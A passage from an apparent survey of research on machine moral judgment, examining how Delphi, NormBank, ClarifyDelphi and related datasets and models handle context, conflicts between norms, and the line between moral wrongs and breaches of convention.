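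For norm conflicts, Delphi's score on size matters more than its perfect score on direction. Almost everyone agrees that saving a child counts in favour of killing a bear, but people disagree about whether it counts enough to make the killing acceptable. A model could get the direction of every consideration right and still prioritise the wrong norm in many cases by giving them the wrong weights. On this test, only about three quarters of Delphi's changes matched people's in both direction and size.

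The test is also a limited measure of how Delphi handles conflicts between norms. The researchers who built Delphi wrote the situations, and there are only 259 of them. Many of the added circumstances make an act worse, or remove the reason against it, without introducing a competing norm. Judging these cases correctly is part of understanding norms in context, but it doesn't require deciding between two norms that both apply.

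### Agreement on held-out items

Delphi's best-known score comes from a larger and easier test, which used items from the Commonsense Norm Bank that the researchers had kept out of training. The table shows the overall scores. The worked examples are items that the researchers put in the prompt, along with their answers, to show the model what to do.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Overall score |
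|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |
| Delphi | None | 92.8% |

Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two human ratings, in which workers found 91.2% of its free-form phrases and 94.3% of its yes/no answers plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% comes from an automatic check instead, because without examples it only chose between classes. Delphi scored about 96% on that check, so the gap was wider than in the published figures.

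The yes/no format probably makes Delphi look better at moral judgment than it is. Delphi classified 98.0% of these statements correctly, but a program created half of them by reversing rules. To do well, a model mainly has to detect that a statement like "it's rude to protect the feelings of others" has the wrong judgment attached.

Free-form items are harder, and Delphi's score on them depends on the number of classes. When Jiang and colleagues merged "good" with "discretionary", Delphi chose the correct class 93.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for always choosing the more common answer. With all three classes kept separate, it was correct 80.4% of the time. The researchers reasonably merged the two because the boundary between them is often unclear for harmless acts, such as eating apples, where the choice of label matters little. The difference can matter a great deal when norms conflict.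 If someone could break a promise to help a stranger, calling this "good" recommends doing it, while calling it "discretionary" leaves the choice open. About two thirds of Delphi's errors on the three-class test were confusions between these two classes.

### How much did the crowd's labels add?

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's and GPT-4's lower scores that language models need explicit moral teaching. Those models are now old, and later work with the same data suggests that models learn more of the necessary knowledge in pretraining than this conclusion implies.

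In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four openly available models on 2,024 yes/no items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." Llama-3.1-70B, with no training beyond pretraining, got about 75% right when they asked it directly. They then used a method that needs no human labels and instead searches for a set of true and false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. These labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models, about as accurate as models fine-tuned on human labels.

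Delphi's 98.0% on yes/no items is still much higher, although the samples and methods differ. Some of that lead may come from learning patterns specific to this dataset, such as how the program reverses a rule. Delphi's training results also suggest that much of its accuracy comes from pretraining. Jiang and colleagues reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training set, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with the full set of nearly 1.4 million.

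Accuracy depended on the kind of training examples as well as their number. Using T5-large, a smaller model than Delphi's, the researchers compared two training sets. One contained only simple acts, such as "ignoring". The other mixed these with compound cases, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours". The mixed set gave 89.7% accuracy and the simple set 87.1%, even though the simple set was seven times larger.

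This is useful evidence that a model learns more about context from examples that include it, but weaker evidence about conflicts between norms. The researchers counted a case as compound if it contained a word such as "after", "but" or "when", so "looking after a child" would count although it involves no conflict. By the same criterion, about 93% of the training data is compound. If the held-out items have a similar make-up, the mixed training set also resembled the test more closely, which would improve the model's results whether or not it had learned to combine considerations.

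### What the scores can show about conflicts

Delphi's high agreement with the crowd on held-out items shows that it can predict people's usual reactions to a wide variety of acts it has not seen, not just retrieve memorized answers. It could hardly handle conflicts between norms without this ability. But the held-out items come from the same sources and templates as the training items, so they have the same gaps.

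The templates attach a situation to an act without changing the act's label, so a model that ignored every attached situation would be correct on those items as often as on the bare acts. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether Delphi uses context, and the much smaller test on 259 situations is better evidence.

Real conflicts may also be too rare to affect the average. If 5% of the held-out items contained a serious norm conflict, Delphi could get all of them wrong or all of them right and still score 92.8%, because it gets 7.2% of items wrong in total. The items aren't labeled for conflicts, so the overall score can't distinguish between these cases.

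*A Word on Machine Ethics*, a 2021 response to the first Delphi paper, questions how anyone could establish that the Commonsense Norm Bank represents the situations that call for moral judgment. The response also objects that the data mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi returns "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a matter of religion. Jiang and colleagues defend including a wide range of norms, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional ones. Even if they are right, Delphi could score well on average over such a mixture and still do poorly on cases where a religious rule conflicts with a medical need.

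A model can also give the expected answer for the wrong reasons. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Across GPT-4.1 and three small open models, the passages shifted verdict probabilities by an average of 6 to 48 percentage points. The largest shifts were in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model than Delphi. These results show that current accuracy tests can miss this weakness, though not that Delphi has it.

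The workers who rated Delphi's answers judged whether each one was plausible. That works well for "helping a friend", because "it's bad" would be an absurd answer. But for a lie to protect a loved one's feelings, a reasonable person might find both "it's wrong" and "it's okay" plausible. The workers would then mark Delphi correct whichever norm it favored.

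## How can a dataset record the circumstances that change a norm?

Two people who disagree about whether a kind lie is acceptable may be imagining different lies, one about a haircut and the other about a medical diagnosis. Some of the disagreement over norm conflicts would disappear if the data recorded which circumstances change the judgment. Workers wrote down those circumstances for NormBank. ClarifyDelphi is a model that asks the user for a missing circumstance, and delta-Rules-of-Thumb is a large collection of circumstances written by language models.

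### Norms that hold by default

A defeasible norm holds by default, but a further fact about the situation can cancel it. Dancing is fine in many casual settings, for example, but not for an adult visiting a dying relative in hospital.

Logicians call reasoning with defeasible norms non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion. A further fact can then restore it. It is rude to shout in a library, but fine if the library is on fire, and wrong again if the firefighters have asked for silence so that they can hear someone who is trapped. Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise never removes a conclusion. If all squares have four sides and this shape is a square, it has four sides, whatever else one learns about it.

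Ziems and colleagues give an example in which two conditions change a norm only in combination. It is okay for a waiter to drink soda, and it is okay to drink soda while working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A dataset that recorded the effect of one condition at a time would give the wrong answer for the two together.

However, a dataset can't record every combination of circumstances, because twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million. Workers have to choose which combinations are worth recording, and a model has to generalise from those.

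### Starting from the behaviour

For Social Chemistry 101, workers read a situation and wrote down rules. Ziems and colleagues instead gave each worker a setting and a behaviour, such as asking for a toothbrush at a dentist's office. The worker then wrote down the conditions under which the behaviour would be expected, okay, and unexpected. Stories contain few exceptions because they mostly show people behaving normally in normal conditions, but a worker who has to fill in all three labels for one behaviour must think of exceptions.

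Workers built their answers from a taxonomy called SCENE, short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared people in social life to actors playing roles in front of an audience.

| Part of SCENE | What it describes | Examples | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The kind of place | Restaurant, bus, elevator | 129 |
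| Environment | Conditions in that place | Noise, time of day, country, formality | 404 |
| Role | The part a person plays there | Waiter, customer | 928 |
| Attribute | A property of the person | Age, religion, diet | 578 |
| Behaviour | What the person does | Drinking alcohol, going on a date | About 113 per setting |

GPT-3 generated the roles and behaviours. The researchers also prompted it for unexpected behaviours so that the list would include more than typical ones. Workers could add their own conditions, which they rarely needed to do for roles (9% of the time) but did for 59% of conditions about what else the person was doing.

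Workers first had to pass a test on combining conditions. One question was about when it would be unexpected to eat shrimp in a restaurant. The wrong answer required the diner to be Jewish *and* Hindu *and* vegan *and* vegetarian, when any one of these would be enough. Workers earned a median of $30 an hour, including a bonus for every condition they added. The bonus encouraged detail, but it also paid for conditions that made no difference.

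The finished dataset has 155,000 norms covering 70,000 situations, with an average of 2.63 conditions per norm. One entry concerns smoking a cigar in a limousine. In logical form, it reads:

**okay**(smoke a cigar, limousine) **if**
age of smoker = adult
**and** age of other person ≠ grade-schooler or younger
**and** other person's attitude to smoking ≠ bothered by smoke
**and** limousine's rules ≠ forbid smoking

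Workers could also join several such lists with "or". Spitting at the dentist's is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient and is checking in. This format can express any combination of yes-or-no conditions, including those in the example of the waiter's soda.

NormBank improves on Delphi's training data, where templates attached a situation to an act without changing its label. In NormBank, the conditions determine the label. Ziems and colleagues point out that Delphi considers it inappropriate to yell or to ask people about their sex life. In NormBank, for example, yelling is acceptable when riding a roller coaster, and a doctor may ask about a patient's sex life at a routine checkup.

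The entries list conditions without giving the reasons behind them or how much weight each should get. Three of the cigar conditions presumably protect different things: a child's health, another passenger's comfort and the owner's authority over the car. The entry's conditions are together enough to make smoking okay, but the entry doesn't specify what happens if one of them fails. For example, it doesn't settle whether smoking is okay if the other passenger is mildly bothered by smoke but it is the smoker's last evening alive.

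Like Delphi's verdicts on the library, the format doesn't show whether something more important outweighs a norm or the norm no longer serves its purpose. It would list both a fire and a closed library as conditions for the label "okay".

### What "expected" hides

NormBank's labels make it hard to tell which kind of norm an entry describes, because "expected" can mean either required or very likely, and "unexpected" can mean either forbidden or very unlikely. For example, two entries that Ziems and colleagues print use "unexpected" for a barista talking about sex at a café and for someone growing tomatoes in a freezing garden without a greenhouse. Growing the tomatoes is unlikely because it would waste seeds, whereas the barista's customers might well complain.

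*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, drinking there is still not a norm, because the landscape produces the pattern. A pattern is a norm only if the community keeps it going, typically through social pressure. By this test, the tomato entry does not describe a norm.

Suppose the gardener has promised a neighbour to plant the tomatoes today, and the barista has promised to talk through a friend's sexual problems during a shift. Only the barista's promise conflicts with another norm, because planting the tomatoes is pointless but no norm forbids it. A model that learned only the label "unexpected" for both actions would have no basis for treating the promises differently.

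Sometimes the two senses support opposite labels. Driving slightly over the speed limit on an empty motorway is very likely, which makes it "expected", but also forbidden, which makes it "unexpected". The worker has to pick one label, and the dataset doesn't show which sense they used.

Ziems and colleagues chose this vocabulary because they wanted to describe observable social life without deciding what people ought to do. The vocabulary suits a robot that has to anticipate how people will behave, but it doesn't help decide which norm should take priority, because that depends on what norms require and habits don't require anything.

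### Do other people agree with the conditions?

Other people checked a sample of the situations that workers had written and judged that the conditions led to the label in only 55% of them. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in what people know and believe. For example, one worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and someone unfamiliar with the custom marked it as unexpected.

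In that case, the worker was right and the checker was wrong, so 55% may understate how accurate the data are. The figure still fits poorly with the paper's claim that a majority can agree on NormBank's norms, unlike moral dilemmas. The checkers also rated conditions written by a version of GPT-3 correct more often (61%) than those written by workers. The paper suggests this is probably because GPT-3 tends to describe more typical situations. NormBank was meant to add unusual circumstances, but these are also the ones that other people are least able to confirm.

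Models could still learn a good deal from the data. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, predicted the label from a setting, a behaviour and a set of conditions. It scored an F1 of 72.1 out of 100 and was correct 75.4% of the time. None of the test pairings of setting and behaviour appeared in the training set, so the model couldn't look up the answer. Some of its success may come from how workers phrase conditions. The conditions for "okay" often say that an obstacle is absent, as in the cigar entry, so a list full of "not" may be a clue to the label whatever the behaviour is.

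Ziems and colleagues also tested whether training on NormBank helps with other tasks. In one, the model sees two acts from the Scruples collection and must choose the one that people judged worse. Training on NormBank beforehand raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1%. Training beforehand on SocialIQa, a set of quiz questions about people's motives and reactions, raised it to 70.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from extra practice with social situations in general rather than from learning about circumstances. On longer real-life anecdotes, NormBank raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 68.7%.

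### Asking for the missing fact

A system can ask the user about the circumstance that matters instead of storing every relevant one in advance. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to do this. If someone is offering a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because the verdict may differ between a colleague and a toddler. "When did you offer it?" is much less useful because few answers would change the verdict.

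The researchers first paid workers to write questions about 6,425 situations, with five workers assigned to each. Workers imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice, and wrote the question whose answer would most help them judge the situation. Two workers asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations.

Training then went as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a T5 model on the workers' questions, so that it could write a question about any situation.
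2. They trained a second model to invent two answers to each question, one that strengthens the usual judgment of the act and one that weakens it.
3. A further model merged each answer with the situation, giving a description such as "refraining from doing something bad when you're angry".
4. Delphi judged both descriptions, giving a probability for each of its three classes.
5. The question earned a reward according to how far apart the two sets of probabilities were. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusted the question model, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

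The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P is Delphi's distribution after the weakening answer, Q is its distribution after the strengthening answer, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum over the classes of P × log(P/M). Suppose Delphi gives coffee for a toddler a 90% chance of "bad" and 10% of "discretionary", and coffee for a colleague 90% "good" and 10% "discretionary". With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. If the time of day made no difference to Delphi's probabilities, asking about it would earn 0.

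To evaluate the questions, workers first judged a situation. They then said whether they could think of an answer to a question that would change their mind, and one that would make them more certain. The table gives the scores out of 1.

| How the system chooses its question | Could change the judge's mind | Could do both |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Always asks a "why" question | 0.41 | 0.37 |
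| Writes many questions and keeps the one that moves Delphi most | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Same question model without reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but for about half of ClarifyDelphi's questions, judges couldn't think of any answer that would change their minds. Always asking "why" worked fairly well, which suggests that a person's motive is often the missing circumstance.

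The third system shows a weakness in the reward. It searches for questions that change Delphi's verdict, and the invented answers flipped it 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi. Yet people found its questions less useful. The details that change Delphi's verdicts evidently differ from those that matter to people, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that relying heavily on Delphi's probabilities can pass on its errors. If Delphi gives too much weight to some detail, the question model is rewarded for asking about it.

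Some of ClarifyDelphi's questions are misdirected in this way. For "stealing money from your parents", it generated a question about how the person stole the money and, given the answer that it came from a wallet, a question about how much. The amount matters, but neither question would reveal that the money was for urgent medicine. For "being out after curfew", it generated a question about whether the person had permission, which is the right thing to find out.

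A good question can make a norm conflict much easier to judge, because the answer replaces the reader's assumptions about the stakes with facts. But after the user answers, Delphi still produces the verdict without a separate step for comparing the norms.

### Generating circumstances in bulk

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had language models write circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable and explain why each one matters. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to get out of control. Their dataset, delta-Rules-of-Thumb, contains 578,000 such circumstances for about 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101.

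The researchers first had GPT-3 write 212,000 contexts for 60,000 actions. Many were poor, so they paid workers to rate about 20,000 machine-written contexts, with three workers rating each, and trained a "critic" model to predict the ratings. They used the critic to select 85,000 training examples, then fine-tuned a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters on those examples.

The small model then produced its own training data. For each new action, it wrote ten contexts in each direction. The critic removed the bad ones, and another filter removed any context that meant the same as one already kept. The researchers trained the model on what was left and repeated the process. Finally, they generated contexts for the remaining actions, kept only those the critic scored above 0.96, and trained a last model on the complete dataset.

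People rated 85.9% of a sample of the dataset's contexts valid, meaning that the context moved the act's acceptability in the intended direction. They rated 98.5% of the reasons valid. When each model supplied a single unfiltered context, people rated 54% of the first small model's contexts valid, 71% of the last model's and 56% of GPT-3's. Rao and colleagues also report that the last model beat GPT-4 by 86% to 77%, but that comparison favours their model because it was scored by the same critic that had chosen the training data.

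The remaining mistakes include contexts that make no difference, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship", and contexts that have the opposite of the intended effect. For example, when asked for a context that would make offering people money less acceptable, the model suggested that the recipient was in financial difficulty.

Unlike a NormBank entry, these examples often include the competing consideration. For "not wanting to be friends with my ex", which is normally okay, one weakening context is that the former couple have children together. The reason given is that raising them will be harder and the children may be confused. The entry therefore describes a conflict between the freedom to choose one's friends and an obligation to one's children, which neither Delphi's "it's okay" nor a list of conditions would show.

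But the entry only shows that children make the refusal *less* acceptable, not whether it is still acceptable. Raters could say whether a context made a significant or a slight difference, and they called about four fifths of the valid contexts significant, but even a significant difference may not change the verdict. Delphi had the same problem when it was tested on changing circumstances. It always got the direction of the change right but often got the size wrong.

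The filtering probably also removed many of the hardest cases. All three raters agreed on a context's validity only 57% of the time. Rao and colleagues tested the critic only on contexts where all the raters had agreed, so its 86% accuracy was measured on the clearer examples. A critic that passes only contexts it rates valid with high confidence will tend to favour circumstances whose effect is obvious, like driving drunk in a borrowed car, over those whose effect is disputed, where people need the most help.

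### What newer models can do without these datasets

Language models can now predict many simple effects of circumstance without a special dataset. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had 555 people in the United States rate the appropriateness of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was asked to predict the average while participants gave their own ratings. But the model still had to take the situation into account to predict the averages so well.

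People rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. They rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, and all four models tested predicted less than 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured reading hymns and scripture in church, and saw mumbling as the considerate way to talk during a film. If so, the models relied on each behaviour's usual reputation in situations that reverse it. These are the simplest non-monotonic cases, with one behaviour and one setting. The test didn't include cases that need a combination of conditions, such as the waiter's soda.

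Culture is a circumstance that the models handle much less well. NormBank has a field for the country, but workers in the United States filled it in. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four recent models with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also poorly predicted which societies would be more accepting of a behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. So a model may predict Americans' reactions to a custom well but predict reactions elsewhere poorly.

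The circumstance that most affects moral judgments also differs between models and people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then changed one element of the description by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The stated benefit had the largest effect on most models. In a small survey of 132 people, the close relationship had the largest effect (12 points) and the stated benefit the smallest (8 points).

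But only the family tie adds a new fact. The other two changes emphasise consequences that were already part of the dilemma, so a model that changes its judgment may be reacting to the emphasis. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas also didn't always agree with them on how much each change mattered. A dataset with one verdict per act would miss this difference.

Researchers can also infer from people's judgments which circumstances matter. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts, including lying to support someone and stealing. They asked 101 people whether they would blame the act, support it or stay neutral. Their system, COMETH, groups scenarios about the same act that drew a similar spread of answers. A language model then describes what the scenarios in each group have in common. COMETH learns a weight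 for each of these features, whereas NormBank's conditions are unweighted.

COMETH matched the most common human answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models given only the scenario. Guessing among the three possible answers would do about as well as those models, so they are a weak baseline. The features can also be ambiguous. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night, and the system records "armed attacker". The scenario mentions no weapon except the farmer's. If the label refers to the farmer, it adds little, but if it refers to the stranger, the system has wrongly added the detail that would most strongly justify the shooting.

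In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant norm from a scene. A person asks a robot for "the mug" when there are several nearby, some clean and some dirty. The right mug is a clean one if the person is serving drinks, but a dirty one if they are washing up. GPT-4.1 chose the right object 57% of the time from the description alone. A precise description in formal logic raised this only to 60%, but adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. The model could apply the norms almost perfectly once it had them, so its main difficulty was working out which norm the scene called for.

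Two of the nine categories involve norm conflicts, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first. The rule for that category already gives hazards priority, so a model that receives the rule does not have to weigh the two norms. Human answers were also least decisive in the two conflict categories, where 37% and 31% of answers picked only the object that the researchers considered correct, compared with about half or more for most of the ordinary norms.

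## Can these models tell a breach of convention from a moral wrong?

Someone who notices a fire in a library shouts at once, because keeping quiet matters far less than getting people out. Many conflicts between a convention and a moral rule are this easy to resolve if you know that breaking the convention does little harm. A model that has learned only that shouting in a library and leaving people in danger are both "bad" has no information about which does more harm.

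### Turiel's test

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children treat moral and conventional norms differently. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, had held that children under about six understand wrong behaviour as little more than what gets punished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's test, in which a researcher tells a child about a broken rule and then asks questions about it. The table shows the questions and the answers Turiel expected for two typical breaches.

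| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | Serious | Minor |
| Would it be wrong at another school, or at another time? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Would it be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the child | People expect ordinary clothes at school |

By their fourth birthday, most children responded differently to moral wrongs than to breaches of convention. Later studies found much the same pattern in adults and in people of many nationalities and religions, according to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007).

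For norm conflicts, seriousness is the most useful of these criteria. The others help to identify what kind of norm someone has broken, but that alone doesn't settle which norm should take priority. Breaking a promise to phone at noon is a small moral wrong, and it may matter less than turning up to a funeral in fancy dress. Some philosophers have held that moral principles override all other kinds by definition, which would fix the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither this nor any other proposed condition for counting a principle as moral came close to general agreement.

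### Ketchup on a Caesar salad

Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on 16 short scenes that psychologists had written as breaches of convention. In one, a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad at lunch. A group of 330 people had rated how wrong such behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 0.2. Delphi classed 11 of the 16 scenes as wrong, including the ketchup, and none as discretionary. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi seems unable to separate moral questions from matters of personal taste.

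Delphi's lack of "discretionary" verdicts is less serious than it sounds, because the other five scenes must have been classed as "good", which the demo also used for answers as lukewarm as "It's ok". The 11 negative verdicts are a bigger problem, although comparing them with people's ratings is slightly unfair. People rated how wrong the behaviour was, whereas Delphi's negative class also covers acts that are merely rude or disgusting. Someone could find the salad revolting, rate it 0 for wrongness and still think "bad" the best of Delphi's three classes. A negative verdict is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has done something wrong.

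Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi five stories that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote to provoke disgust without describing any harm. In one, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house, and the family cooks and eats it because they have heard that dog meat is delicious. Haidt told these stories to people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities and asked whether anyone was hurt. Poorer people were more likely than richer people to treat the acts as moral wrongs, and this difference was larger than the difference between cities.

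People whose morality centres on harm and personal freedom mostly did not condemn the five acts. Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires resembled theirs, so Fraser and colleagues expected it to be tolerant too, but it condemned all five.

Plenty of people would agree with Delphi about the dog, so these verdicts are not mistakes like the ketchup verdict, but it is unclear what produced them. Royzman (2011) describes an experiment on two supposedly harmless acts, spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings. Seeing harm in an act was a better predictor of moralising it than having negative feelings about it. Delphi may have learned to associate such acts with harm, or it may simply have learned that sentences about cutting up a pet usually describe something bad, and either would produce the same verdict.

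### A label that Delphi never saw

The data behind Delphi at one stage included a label that separated moral rules from social norms. Forbes and colleagues had workers sort each rule of thumb by category. Their example of a moral rule was that it's wrong to turn your back on friends who need your help, and their example of a social norm was that it's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost.

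Jiang and colleagues list the fields they took from Social Chemistry 101 to train Delphi. The list doesn't include each rule's category, or the moral foundations that would have marked the rules about care or fairness.

Forbes and colleagues had described "bad" as "frowned upon, rude, unkind, bad", such as littering, and "very bad" as spiteful, malicious or insulting, such as slashing tyres. Jiang and colleagues removed this difference of degree when they reduced the five steps to three classes for Delphi, which gave littering and slashing tyres the same label.

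The middle step may explain the ketchup example better than the missing category does. Forbes and colleagues labelled it "expected/OK" and described it as "normal; generally expected by society". Ketchup on a Caesar salad is harmless but not normal, so it doesn't fit. It isn't considerate or generous either, which rules out the two steps above. A worker who had to place it somewhere might well choose "bad", and a model trained on such choices would learn to treat odd behaviour as bad.

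Restoring the category label would probably have helped only a little. Forbes and colleagues warned that the lines between the categories are not always clear. The project also left out some of Turiel's questions. Workers recorded whether an action was legal where they lived, but not whether it would still be wrong elsewhere or with permission.

Keeping all five steps of the social judgment would have been a simpler improvement. It would have separated the tyre example from the litter example, but not rudeness from unkindness, which share a step.

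### How much do "rude" and "wrong" preserve?

Delphi's short phrase retains some information that the class omits. For items from Social Chemistry 101, the phrase comes from the rule the worker wrote, and English speakers tend to use "rude" for manners and "wrong" for morals. Among the examples that Forbes and colleagues gave workers, it is "rude" to walk away from your boss in mid-conversation and "wrong" to copy someone's answers in an exam. Delphi could learn this pattern, and its answer that speaking loudly in a library is "rude" is consistent with it.

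But the phrases don't reliably show how serious an act is. Each phrase in the table covers one fairly minor act and one that most people would consider worse.

| Delphi's phrase | Less serious act | More serious act |
|---|---|---|
| It's rude | Speaking loudly in a library | Doing so after lying to others that the library is on fire |
| It's wrong | Ignoring your boss's call during working hours | Killing a bear |
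| It's bad | Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy | Helping a friend spread fake news |

By these phrases, missing a call from the boss is "wrong" while a false fire alarm is only "rude".

These are only a few examples from a large model, but Jiang and colleagues' scoring of Delphi would not have revealed the problem even if it were widespread. Their automatic score sorted about 1,000 phrases into two groups, positive and negative, so a model that answered "it's rude" where the stored phrase was "it's wrong" lost no points. The human raters judged only whether a phrase was plausible, so they could have accepted that answer too.

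The loss matters when someone has to choose between two bad options. Suppose a wedding guest notices during a speech that the person in the next seat is choking. Interrupting the speech is rude and ignoring the person is wrong, so Delphi would probably put both acts in the same class. It might still give a sensible verdict on the whole description, "interrupting a speech to help someone who is choking", as it does for shouting about a fire. It would then be relying on similar combinations in its training data, because the separate verdicts don't show which breach is worse.

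### Is there a line to draw?

Jiang and colleagues hold that there is "no conceptually coherent distinction" between moral and conventional norms, citing the philosopher Stephen Stich and two studies his argument draws on, by Kelly and colleagues and by Fessler and colleagues.

Kelly and colleagues noticed that earlier studies used only schoolyard harms, even when testing imprisoned psychopathic murderers, so they gave 1,635 adults online a wider range. In one case, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. One version is set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and widely accepted, and the other on an American cargo ship in 2004. If people treat the rule against harming others as general, they should condemn both officers. Another case concerns whether a teacher may spank a pupil, and varies whether the authorities allow it. Kelly and colleagues found that people's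 answers about these harms did not follow the pattern Turiel's account predicts. Fessler and colleagues found similar departures in a study of seven societies.

Other studies suggest that Turiel's criteria also give conflicting answers for acts that seem to harm nobody. American college students judged disgusting breaches of table manners to be serious and wrong whatever an authority says, but not wrong everywhere. Orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it a grave moral wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that they believed this would deny the father's soul salvation, so they did think it caused harm. His reply is good, but it makes the line between convention and morality depend on what people believe about the world, which a short description of an act doesn't include.

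Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the argument from the whipping study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's pattern identifies moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues therefore state the sceptical view more firmly than the evidence allows, but the view is respectable and a fair reason to collect both kinds of norm in one dataset.

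The critics' main finding, that Turiel's criteria don't reliably go together, is not a good reason to drop the information about seriousness. Even if they are right, people can still judge how serious each breach is, and Kelly and colleagues themselves asked participants to rate behaviour from 0 ("not at all bad") to 9 ("very bad"). A system needs these degrees more when there is no sharp line between moral and conventional norms. If every norm were clearly one or the other, the system could at least try the crude policy of always putting the moral one first. If many norms are in between, the only way to compare them is by how much is at stake.

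### What the internal components of newer models show

General-purpose models can write convincingly about both moral wrongs and breaches of convention. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people compared human-written and computer-written explanations of why certain acts were wrong, on a scale from −5 to +5 where negative scores favoured the computer. The median score was −0.9 for moral wrongs, such as punching a boy in the face, and −0.4 for breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. But explaining each kind of breach well on its own doesn't show that a model can compare them.

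Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers use this activity to detect which moral concern a text involves. This leaves open whether the components that produce a moral verdict deal only with morality. They might handle judgments of every kind, or just respond to the word "morally" in the question.

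Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested whether 14 openly available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters distinguish moral norms from other norms. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or two. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally. "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party" and "avoiding the host" differ in etiquette. Other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the other pairs 0.2.

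The experiment then went as follows:

1. The model completed a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is". Its score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".
2. The researchers ran the worse phrase again, but copied in the output of one attention head from the better phrase. An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier words. The change in the score was that head's effect.
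3. They divided the size of each head's effect by the total for all heads, to get its share:

share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / sum of |effect| over all heads

4. They took the ten heads in each model that an earlier search had linked most strongly to moral answers, and divided these heads' share on moral pairs by their share on pairs about other norms.

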